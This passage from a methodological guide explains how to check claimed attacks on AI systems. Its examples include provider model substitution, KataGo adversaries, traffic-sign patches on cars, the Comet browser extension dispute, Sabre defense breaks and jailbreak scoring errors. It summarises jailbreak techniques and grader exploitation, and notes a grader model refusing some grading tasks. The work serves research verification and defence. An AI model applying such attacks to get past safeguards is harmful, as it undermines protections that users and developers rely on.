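Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If replies from different sources also match at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, D is 6, and the repeated draws show whether chance could easily produce a gap that large. An auditor who can't collect enough trusted replies for this can instead shuffle the existing replies between the two sources, though this may make the test less sensitive.

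By design, the test wrongly flags a faithful service at most about 5% of the time. How often it misses a change depends on what the provider has changed. The median detection rate was 77.4% across various compressed models and models with watermarks (slight biases in word choice that make text traceable). The test was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a different model, except within the Llama family, where it told the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 apart 75% of the time.

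Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter 1% threshold. Eleven differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

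An attack on "Llama 3.1 8B" through one of the flagged services is evidence about that service, and a verifier should repeat it on Meta's own weights before attributing the result to the model. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so expense is no reason to skip one. An audit should use prompts like those in the attack, because Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia fragments but failed on programming and chat prompts.

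Later work gives reasons not to rely heavily on a pass. Cai and colleagues ran the same kind of test against 8-bit copies. With smaller models, it caught the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. With larger models, it worked until the provider mixed the two versions, and detection fell to about 5% when a fifth of the replies came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit compression, so its sensitivity evidently varies with the model and the set-up. A verifier can measure this sensitivity by first running the test on a copy they have compressed themselves.

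Cai and colleagues also warn that running the same weights on different software can trigger the test. They count this as a false positive, which is right when checking whether a provider is cheating its customers. But the result is useful to someone checking an exploit, because the software is part of the attacked system.

Unofficial resellers are a further risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three such "shadow APIs", using some prompts from the jailbreak research collections AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from the official models on science and mathematics questions. According to the paper, passing does not prove that a reseller serves the official model, since the test covers only the samples collected.

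Other methods have their own gaps:

- Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a system prompt telling it to call itself LLaMA often changes the answer.
- Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token is more sensitive, but it requires a trusted copy of the weights and a provider that reveals the probabilities.
- Some processors have a sealed area that can prove which code and weights it ran. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, this cost less than 3% of total output when the server was busy. The provider has to opt in, and users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
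- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers another statistical test, designed to detect fine-tuning and jailbreaking as well as compression and replacement.

When a model's weights are secret, an outsider still has no trusted copy to test against, but the equality test can compare the service's current replies with earlier ones if someone saved them. Researchers who attack a hosted model should therefore save a few hundred ordinary replies on the day of the attack. Without them, a verifier whose attack fails six months later may be unable to tell whether the claim was wrong or the model has changed.

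### Judging an unusual setting

Once a verifier knows the settings, they have to decide whether those settings make the test unfair. They can ask whether a setting is the default, whether people use it in practice, and whether the attacker could choose it. A non-default value doesn't make the test unfair if many users run it or if the attacker controls it. The most informative check is a sweep, which repeats the attack while changing one setting step by step.

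In their 2024 work on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues tested official networks and also tried to build a more robust one. They started from the June 2022 network that the original attack had beaten, then alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. After nine rounds they had a victim called v9, which they attacked with new adversaries. They plot win rates over a wide range of visits, and the table lists some of the points that they report as numbers in the paper or on their website.

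| Victim | Attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v9 (the researchers' own network) | Stalling | 91.5% | 5% | – |
| v9 | Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| v9 | Iterated | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |

The gift attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones that it cannot safely recapture. All the others capture a ring-shaped group.

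The 512-visit results alone would make the stalling attack look like the most dangerous one against v9. In the sweep, that attack nearly stops working at 4,096 visits, while the iterated attack still wins 42% of games at 16 times as many visits. Readers could not have predicted this from the training conditions, because none of these adversaries trained against a victim using more than 512 visits.

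The victim played at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues treat as the threshold for superhuman play. But 4,096 visits are enough to stop the stalling and atari attacks, and they take only about two seconds on high-end consumer hardware, based on the speed given earlier of over an hour for ten million visits. The person running KataGo chooses the number of visits, and an opponent ordinarily can't lower it. These two attacks therefore matter mainly to people who run the program on slow machines or want very fast moves.

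Any opponent does worse as the victim searches more, so an adversary's falling win rate should be compared with an ordinary opponent's. Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each victim improved against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The strongest adversaries' win rates fell less than that copy's, so extra search helped the victim less against them than in ordinary play. The win rates of the gift and atari attacks fell quickly.

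Because v9 is not a KataGo release, quoting 91.5% as a win rate against KataGo misidentifies the victim. When both used 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat v9 in 66% of games. The last three rows of the table support claims about official networks, but only about the specific networks tested. The continuous attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but 3% against its May 2024 successor, which had been trained on positions from that attack.

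Reports that people can copy these attacks need the same care. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, describes how Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with the gift attack when the network used a single visit. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine won with the big cyclic attack at 4,096 visits after only two failures. That win is much stronger evidence that a person could use the method against a well-configured program.

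### A default that the attack needed

The stalling adversary begins by passing several times. If it plays Black and passes on an empty board, White can pass too and win at once on the points it gets for moving second. KataGo's conservativePass option prevents this by making the program avoid passes that would end the game early. According to FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the option is on by default, and turning it off defeats the adversary. The paper makes a narrower claim, that the attack then stops working when the adversary plays Black.

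Since conservativePass is on by default, the researchers did nothing unfair by leaving it on. But the written claim should mention it, because users can turn it off. The researchers reply that if they had trained with it off, they would probably have found a different cyclic attack. That seems likely, because every defence they tried eventually lost to a newly trained adversary, but they did not run that training. Retraining also does not always produce a strong attack. The atari and stalling adversaries both stopped improving before they could beat v9 at high search. The evidence supports "this adversary beats v9 at 512 visits with conservativePass on", but does not show how v9 would do against an adversary trained with the option off.

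Differences between training and evaluation settings can also mislead. During training, KataGo normally turns off one of its methods for choosing moves because this helps it learn, then turns it back on for real play. At first the new adversaries trained against victims in the weaker training mode, and they did much better there than in evaluation. The researchers eventually changed more than 20 of the victim's settings to make training and evaluation more alike. A success rate taken from a training log would have measured the attack against a version of KataGo that ordinary users do not run.

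### From an image model to a car on the road

A physical product has settings that don't appear in any configuration file, such as its speed and the light around it. The traffic-sign study by Wang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, shows how to test a deployed system well and how hard it is to cover the conditions of real use. Its main result, described earlier, was that 28 of 30 combinations failed against commercial cars.

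The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed-limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. The team tried three published attacks on each pair, all using printed patches stuck to the sign, and prepared each attack on two public image-recognition models. They drove each car towards the sign three times for every combination, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons with the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. The cars displayed clean signs in all 15 runs, so the failures to display a sign under attack were not due to a fault in the cars or the site.

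Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and neither attack worked on that car's reading of speed limits. Another attack failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. A single failed combination is weak evidence, much weaker than the overall pattern, because each combination was run only three times. An attack that works a third of the time would fail all three runs about 30% of the time.

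The success rule was whether the dashboard showed the sign when the driver needed it. Earlier papers had usually counted the share of camera images in which the attack worked. The two measures can differ greatly if the car has the memory for signs described earlier. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember the sign, and let *x* be the attack's chance of success in each. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed in every stretch, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once:

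chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the false-sign attack about 97%. The researchers used a version of this formula to recalculate results on image models whose weights the attacker knew. The success rate of one attack, RP2, fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

Their evidence that memory protected the commercial cars is mixed. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still remembered the sign. The fourth did not, yet every attack on it failed, and the only car fooled by any attack was one of the three that remembered. So memory may explain some of the failures, but not all of them.

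Based on the formula, the test speed also seems to have favoured the cars. A slower car has more time to detect the sign, which makes *m* larger. If the car needs one second to store a sign in memory, a 30-metre approach contains about 13 stretches at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A patch that works in 90% of stretches would then hide the sign about 25% of the time at 5 mph and 80% at 30 mph. The team chose 5 mph for safety, which is reasonable, but testing a range of speeds on a closed track would be the most useful addition to the study.

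The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because they counted all sales by five brands but tested only one model from each of four, and cars of the same brand may have different systems. The findings are secure only for the four models tested. The study lists five candidates but doesn't identify the one left out or the car the attacks fooled, so an outsider can't directly retest the two successes.

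### Comet: was the installation altered?

A dispute from November 2025 shows how much can depend on the victim's state before the attack starts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The browser-security company SquareX said in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that extensions built into Comet could run any command on the user's computer without explicit permission. They did this through an interface for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI programs to outside tools. SecurityWeek explained in *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* that Comet had two hidden extensions that users could not disable. SquareX demonstrated the problem with a malicious extension that impersonated one of them and eventually ran ransomware.

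Perplexity called SquareX's report "entirely false". In a written reply included in Techplugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*, it said that a person had to turn on developer mode and install the extension by hand, that users consent when they set up a local tool, and that further commands need their confirmation. In a November 20 update to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* (2025), the company added that SquareX's video shows a human doing what SquareX attributed to Comet.

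SquareX agreed about what happened in the video. It told Help Net Security that its staff had turned on developer mode and installed the extension, and that it had never claimed Comet did so itself. It said this was only one way to reach the interface. According to SecurityBrief UK, the researchers said malicious code on Perplexity's own website, or an attack on the network connection to it, could have the same result.

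The demonstration needed a modified installation, as both companies say. The change was to the browser's settings and extensions, not its program code, but an attacker would still need some way to make it on someone else's computer. SquareX's point was that conventional browsers deliberately stop extensions from running programs on the computer. If Comet let an impostor extension do this, an attacker who compromised the browser could also compromise the computer. The video supports that narrower claim, but it does not show an attack on an unaltered Comet installation.

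Later events don't settle the wider claim. Perplexity moved to block the attack while still disputing the report, but a cautious company might do that even if the report were wrong. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, SquareX replied that Comet had received an update after the demonstration and that outside researchers had replicated the attack. Their replication supports the wider claim only if they began with an unaltered installation. A decisive test would use the version of Comet from before the update, with developer mode off and no added extensions. The tester would place harmless code on a simulated copy of Perplexity's website and see whether it could start a program without asking the user.

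## Checking the attackers' code changes

The Comet dispute was about a single installed extension, but a fork of a large program can differ from the original in hundreds of places. Most of these differences may not affect the victim. A checker has to find the ones that do, then work out whether the attack depends on them.

### Listing and sorting the changes

KataGo, like most open-source projects, keeps its history in Git, a version-control program that can compare any two commits line by line. If both the fork and the original are public, the check has six steps:

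1. Find the most recent commit that the fork and the original have in common.
2. List the differences between that commit and the one the attackers ran.
3. Sort each difference by whether it affects only the attacker, only the harness, or the victim's behaviour.
4. Run a parity test, which compares the modified and unmodified victims when nobody is attacking them.
5. Run a revert test, which repeats the attack after removing the changes to the victim.
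6. If the two victims behave differently in either test, restore the changes one at a time to find the cause.

The fork should be compared with the commit it started from. Comparing it with the newest release would mix the attackers' changes with those the developer made after the fork.

The researchers who attacked KataGo made the first two steps fairly easy. Their GitHub repository, *Go Attack* (under FAR AI's account, AlignmentResearch), links to both the fork and the original. It also includes a copy of the fork from before the researchers merged in KataGo 1.12, because some of their adversaries needed the old training software. A checker has to find out which copy played the games in question. For the newer copy, the common commit is the KataGo commit they merged in, not the one they first forked from.

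Sorting the changes takes more care because KataGo's code plays both sides. Wang and colleagues built the adversary's search by modifying KataGo's and disabling some of its usual features, such as random noise that encourages variety. When both players run inside one program, a misplaced condition could apply one of these changes to the victim. The checker can look for this by giving the fork and the original the same positions and comparing the moves they choose. Both should use the same random seed and a single search thread. The positions should include some from games the victim lost, since an accidental change matters most there.

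A change made only for speed, like the parallel threads in KataGo's longest searches, can also belong in the third group.

The list of changed lines doesn't show which changes were active in a particular game. AlignmentResearch's example command for training a cyclic adversary includes an option called "harden-below-visits", set to 100. Judging by the name, it applies the researchers' patch only when the victim uses fewer than 100 visits. The checker therefore needs the launch commands and configuration files as well as the code.

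Published examples need checking too. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games, has sections headed "KataGo without search" and "KataGo with 4096 visits". According to the text, the games in both sections come from the patched victim, while the games at ten million visits come from the unpatched one. Someone who downloaded the files without reading the text could easily test the wrong program.

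### Comparing four results

The parity and revert tests together produce four failure rates, one for each of the two victims with and without the attack. Depending on the system, a failure might be a lost game, a harmful reply or a misclassified image. The table lists the most common patterns.

| Unmodified, no attack | Modified, no attack | Unmodified, attack | Modified, attack | Likely explanation |
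|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | High | The attack works, and the changes did not cause it |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The changes created the weakness |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The changes block an attack that works on the original |
| Low | High | Low | High | The changes damaged the victim, and the attack adds little |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The attack does not work, or the checker is running it wrongly |
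| High | High | High | High | The victim fails anyway, or the scorer counts ordinary behaviour as failure |

Often both the attack and the code changes raise the rate of harmful replies. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 5% of plain requests and a fork of it does so for 15%, and that a jailbreak raises these rates to 40% and 50%. The jailbreak adds 35 percentage points in both cases, so its effect doesn't depend on the fork. But researchers who tested only the fork would report a rate of 50% for the original chatbot instead of 40%.

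In the second row, a low rate in the third column shows only that this particular attack fails on the unmodified victim. That victim may still have much the same weakness, because an attack prepared on a fork can fit the fork too closely to work on the original. The passing adversary, for instance, lost most of its games against a KataGo network older than the one it had trained to beat. To find out whether the unmodified victim has the weakness, the checker has to prepare the attack again with that victim as the target.

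### The patch that stopped KataGo passing

According to FAR AI's *Pass attack*, Wang and colleagues patched the victim so that new adversaries would not get stuck on the passing trick.

KataGo's network and search run as usual, and the patch then sets the probability of passing to zero in the final choice of move. The victim can pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory (territory that no opponent could take). The patch also forbids the victim to play inside that territory. Without this rule, a victim that would otherwise pass would have to put stones there, filling the liberties its own groups needed until it lost the territory.

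This patch changes the victim's behaviour, so both tests are needed. For the parity test, Wang and colleagues played the patched victim against the unpatched one, 1,000 times without search and 1,000 times with 2,048 visits a move. The patched victim won 456 games without search and 461 with it. The researchers described the two as roughly equal in strength.

White's bonus of 6.5 points makes a draw impossible, so two equally strong players would each win about half the games. With a win rate *p* over *n* games, the usual 95% interval is

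p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The intervals for the patched KataGo's win rate are about 42.5–48.7% without search and 43.0–49.2% with it, both entirely below 50%. If the two programs were equally strong, a combined result at least as uneven as 917 wins in 2,000 games would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The patch therefore made KataGo slightly weaker. "Roughly equal" is a fair description for most purposes, but it omits a small, measurable loss. A test of only 100 games could have missed this loss, since 46 wins would give an interval of about 36–56%, which includes 50%.

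A loss of this size in ordinary play is far too small to explain an adversary that wins more than 95% of its games, but the patch could still be responsible. A parity test averages over positions from ordinary play, while an attack relies on positions that rarely occur there. A patch could therefore leave the victim almost as strong as before and still cause it to make serious mistakes in those positions.

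In the revert test, the cyclic adversary, which had trained against patched victims, did just as well at 4,096 visits once the patch was removed. An earlier version of the adversary gave similar results at other settings. Without search, it won 547 of 548 games against the patched victim and all 500 against the unpatched one. At 2,048 visits, it won 72.6% of games against the patched victim and 77.6% against the unpatched one. The adversary did no worse without the patch at any of these settings, so the patch did not cause the cyclic weakness.

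The patch did create a different weakness involving *seki*, a position in which neighbouring black and white groups share their last few liberties. A player who plays on one of the shared points also fills a liberty of their own group, and the opponent can then capture it. Both players therefore leave the area alone, and a player with no useful move elsewhere should pass.

The patch prevents that pass because the shared points are legal moves outside the victim's pass-alive territory. The victim has to play on one of them and lose its stones. Wang and colleagues show such a position, in which the unpatched KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, correctly passes. They also trained an adversary that beat the patched victim by setting up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched one.

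| Attack | Against the unpatched victim | Against the patched victim | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, no search | Wins 99.9% | Loses all 1,000 games | Blocks a real weakness |
| Cyclic, 4,096 visits | Wins 97.3% | Wins 95.7% | Did not cause the weakness |
| Seki | Loses | Wins | Creates the weakness |

All three rows concern the same patch and share the same parity results. No one could have predicted from those results alone which attacks would still work without the patch. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at the seki adversary and tested it only on the patched victim, they would have reported a defeat of KataGo that their own change had made possible. The seki blunder may also explain part of the patched victim's small loss of strength, since sekis sometimes arise in ordinary games.

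The stalling attack, by contrast, exploits a restriction on passing that KataGo applies by default, so the released program has this weakness.

The games without the patch still ran on the researchers' fork, with all their other changes in place. A fuller test would run the adversary from the fork and the victim from an official copy of KataGo, as separate programs that exchange moves through the Go Text Protocol, a standard interface for Go software. AlignmentResearch's repository already includes a set-up for twogtp, a tool that plays two programs against each other in this way.

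Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand on KGS provide most of the missing evidence. But FAR AI notes that the bot he beat there ran a custom version of KataGo, so the wins are slightly weaker evidence about the official release.

### Finding the change responsible

If an attack still works after the checker removes every change to the victim's code, the checker can stop looking for a cause. If it stops working, at least one of the changes was necessary, and the checker can add them back one at a time until the attack works again.

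With many changes, it is faster to restore half of them at once, check whether the attack works, and then split the half that contains the cause. If a single change is responsible, this search finds it among 64 in six rounds. Git's bisect command automates the same search through a project's history.

The number of games needed in each round depends on how much the attack's win rate differs between the two victims. If the attack wins nearly every game against one and almost none against the other, ten games are enough. If it wins 60% against one and 40% against the other, the checker needs more than 100 games per round to keep the chance of a wrong decision near 1%.

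Some weaknesses appear only when two changes are combined, so adding each change to the original code by itself will never reveal them. To find them, the checker should start from the full fork and remove the changes one at a time. If removing either of two changes stops the attack, the attack needed both.

The same approach could have settled the disagreement over the passing attack, in which David Wu's copy of KataGo refused to pass once it searched at all. The suspects were the version, the fork and KataGo's match command, and three short runs on positions from the published games would have separated them:

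1. Run the official version from which the fork began, at the visits used in the original games. If it passes, KataGo's behaviour changed between that version and Wu's.
2. If it doesn't pass, run the fork on the same positions without the match command. If the fork passes, the researchers' changes are responsible.
3. If the fork doesn't pass either, play games with the official version's match command. If the early pass appears only there, the match code is the likely cause.

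### When the published code is wrong

Sometimes the error is in the published code rather than in the attackers' changes. Carlini broke Sabre, an image defence, by correcting one line of its creators' evaluation code. A checker might at first distrust such an attack, because it works only after the attacker has edited the code.

The Sabre defense's published results showed evidence of a fault before anyone changed its code. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that its reported accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, cannot be right. The reported figure was more than 60% against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the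 range. The classifier has to give every grey square the same answer, so with ten digits to choose from it can be right only about 10% of the time. A higher figure means that the attacks in the evaluation missed adversarial examples that exist.

The paper also reported one case in which Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Its authors replied that the defence removes noise from images, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the images alone would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. That seems right. Removing noise might explain why a defence helps on some images, but it doesn't explain why the attacks did worse than leaving the images unchanged, which an attacker can always do.

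Some defences include a step that gives an attacker no useful gradient. A standard way around this is to run the real step when computing the classifier's answer but substitute a simpler function when computing the gradient. The faulty line in Sabre's evaluation code applied this substitution to a step that didn't need it. When Carlini removed the substitution, the classifier gave the same answers as before.

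Sabre's developers responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It rounds the brightness of each pixel, a step their paper had not described. The code calculates the number of decimal places to keep from the largest change an attacker may make to a pixel. For a limit of 0.3, the usual choice on MNIST, it keeps zero decimal places, so every pixel becomes fully black or fully white.

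Rounding hides the gradient. Pixels at 0.20 and 0.21 both become 0, so a tiny change has no measurable effect, even though moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 would switch it from black to white. This time the attack needed the substitution, and the evaluation code had left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

The authors then said that this version was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks for the code or a description of the change, and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success. He published his findings on May 6, 2024. The new code, a 300-line patch, arrived about three weeks later. Carlini broke the new version by disabling one line, the rounding step mentioned in the first section.

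| Version of Sabre | Carlini's change | Effect on the classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Removed an unnecessary substitute for the gradient | None |
| Second, with rounding | Added a substitute for the gradient of the rounding step | None |
| Third | Disabled a rounding line while searching for adversarial images | Could change them, so he restored the line before the final count |

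According to Carlini, Sabre's authors mainly defended their conduct by saying that the added component was not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepted that research code can have bugs, but objected that if Sabre needed the component to resist attack, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the first break was still valid. Carlini's argument is stronger. Authors can reasonably leave minor details to the code, but a component they add to stop a successful attack is not a minor detail of a security claim. The dispute doesn't change the verdict on Sabre, since the versions with the extra components also failed. The written reply quoted in Carlini's paper addresses the earlier breaks but not the last one.

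### Which changes an attacker may make

The Sabre case suggests a test for whether an attacker's change to the victim's code is permissible. The change may affect how the attacker searches for adversarial inputs, provided the threat model allows the attacker the knowledge used in the search, but it must not alter the victim's output on the inputs used to compute the final result.

The simplest way to pass the test is to use any copy of the victim to search for attacks, then count successes on the unmodified one. Carlini did this with Sabre's third version and also sent its authors adversarial images to check. The KataGo patch passes for the same reason in the case of the cyclic attack, as does the deliberate crash that Stevens and colleagues added to OpenCV.

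If attackers claim that a change affects only the gradient, a checker can test this by running a few thousand images through both versions of the classifier and comparing the answers. The answers should match on every image, apart from tiny numerical differences and any randomness built into the defence. This is a much stricter test than comparing average accuracy, because two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time and be wrong about different images.

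A code change that doesn't affect the victim can still invalidate the result if it lets the attacker break the rules. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes such a case. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that combines a network's predictions for an image at several resolutions. The agreed limit on changes to a pixel was 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, but an error in the attack code allowed changes up to 20 times larger, or 63%. A change of 50% is enough to turn any picture into a grey square, so no defence could have worked against the largest changes. When the attacks stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness.

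Subtracting each original image from its adversarial version would catch this error, because it shows how much each pixel changed. An image is disqualified if even one pixel changed by more than the limit. Neither a parity test nor a revert test would have caught the error, because the classifier was never altered.

The test is inconclusive when the bug is in the victim itself. Suppose a released chatbot filter has a typo that makes it skip every message longer than 1,000 characters, and researchers fix the typo before attacking. The fix changes the victim's output, so their result applies to a repaired filter that nobody is running yet. If the attack beats the repaired filter, the result is useful to the developer, but the researchers should also report how the attack does against the released filter, which is probably easier to beat in this case. A different bug might make the released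 filter harder to attack, for instance by making it crash on every suspicious message, and then only the result against the released filter describes what users would experience.

### When the attackers do not release the fork

Researchers may withhold their code because a company owns part of it or because releasing it would make the attack easy to repeat. The checker can often check the claim without most of the code.

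The inputs that caused the failures are the most useful thing to request. A checker who has the adversarial images or prompts can run them on the unmodified victim without knowing how the attackers found them. This amounts to a revert test without access to the fork. It works best when a single input causes the failure. In a game, each move depends on the ones before it, so replaying one win tests only whether the unmodified victim makes the same mistake in the same positions. Even if it doesn't, the adversary might still have beaten it in another way.

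The attackers could also release only their changes to the victim and the commit they apply to. For KataGo, that would have meant the code that restricts passing, which reveals almost nothing about how the adversary plays. A checker could then run the parity test and look for side effects such as the seki blunder. The code for the attacker and the harness would stay hidden, so the checker still couldn't rule out a change that reached the victim by accident.

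If the attackers will release neither, they can at least run both tests themselves and publish all four results, with the number of attempts behind each. This is weaker evidence, because an error in their harness would affect all four results, but it does show whether the changes they know about made a difference. If they don't publish these results either, the claim covers only their own copy of the victim's code. The missing code still doesn't prove that the attack is false.

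The same caution applies to defenders. For six weeks, Sabre's authors said they had a repair but supplied no code, so Carlini could judge only the published version, which failed. He promised to examine the new code when it arrived.

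## Counting successes: scoring errors, test-software bugs and sample size

A checker can test the right version of a system, with all the attackers' changes removed, and still miscount the successful attacks. The scorer has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and readers have to decide how much the total proves. Jailbreak researchers have made large errors at both steps.

### Read the transcripts first

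In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. They printed part of a reply that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and got replies that were mostly empty or incoherent. The full replies contained no usable information about explosives.

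The two teams may have seen similar replies from GPT-4 and scored them differently. According to Souly and colleagues, the earlier paper was one of several that counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, even a rambling non-answer. They also list it among the papers that used human judges, so human scoring doesn't prevent errors when the scoring rule is wrong.

The first check is therefore to read complete transcripts chosen at random from the harness's raw log, because the examples in a paper are usually the most striking ones. If 5% of the reported successes are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false success about 95% of the time. The checker should read some of the reported failures too, because a scorer can miss real successes.

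Souly and colleagues measured how far common scorers differ from human ratings. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies from four models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and the researchers took the median rating for each reply. The simplest scorer, keyword matching, searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. On average, it rated replies 0.48 higher than people did, while OpenAI's moderation filter rated them 0.16 lower. The team's own scorer, which uses a language model to judge whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is, rated them only 0.01 higher. The HarmBench classifier, built by another group, did about as well, so the evidence that keyword matching is badly biased does not depend on the team's own scorer.

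Keyword matching also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked higher tended to be ones people judged less harmful.

Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The three safety-trained models they tested were still not safe, because choosing the most effective jailbreak for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all of them.

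### Other false successes, and a check for each

| Error | How it creates a false success | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer counts every non-refusal | Nonsense, or a repeat of the question, contains no refusal | Score usefulness separately from refusal |
| The harness cuts replies short | The reply turns into a refusal or nonsense after the cut | Raise the length limit and score the whole reply |
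| The harness formats the input or output wrongly | The model misreads the request and produces gibberish | Send ordinary questions through the harness and look for ordinary answers |
| The harness counts errors as wins | A time-out or blank reply contains no refusal, and a crashed game program forfeits | Record errors as a separate category |
| One model guides the attack and grades it | The search finds replies that exploit the grader's mistakes | Have a different scorer, and people, grade the saved replies |

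A dummy victim can detect several of these errors at once. The checker replaces the real model with a short program that always refuses, then one that returns a blank reply, then one that returns an error message. Any success the harness records against these programs is false.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose scorer flagged blank replies, those containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, until the team noticed and filtered them out. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which two scorers often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's typical safe replies as harmful. This error was rare with other models, so a scorer that works well on one victim can fail on another.

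Bugs in a test's interface can also create false successes. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters protecting its Claude model. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. When the challenge opened, the news site VentureBeat reported that an interface bug had let some participants advance without jailbreaking the model. A count of completed levels would therefore have included false successes.

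There is little evidence for the bug. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's account of the challenge, does not mention it, and VentureBeat does not say how many people it affected. But the two accounts are compatible. VentureBeat wrote that nobody had yet broken the model by Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them all in the last two days. All four obtained detailed answers, but Anthropic decided that only one had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on every question. It evidently based that decision on the participants' methods and the replies they got, not on the level counter, so the bug is unlikely to have affected the final result.

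The challenge's automatic grader made the opposite kind of error. It used Claude to compare each reply with one from a model without safeguards, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading everything would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. In most of these cases, the participant had run the grader again.

An earlier contest on a prototype of the filters had a more serious grading problem. Many participants did better by exploiting the grading rules, for example with very long replies, than by defeating the filters. VentureBeat quotes the researchers' conclusion that the weakest component seemed to be "the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves". Nobody won that contest, but a paper reporting only the grader's scores could have presented these tricks as attacks on Claude.

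### One set of replies, three scorers

The clearest measurement of how much the scorer matters is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026. Leon Tu Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models with public weights: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each attack tried to get answers to the same 50 harmful requests. They then applied three scorers:

- Keyword matching.
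- A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies.
- A larger model, Qwen3-30B, following the written instructions for Souly and colleagues' scorer and counting a success when the combined score was above 0.5.

The table gives the share of requests that each scorer counted as successes, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
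|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the victim itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
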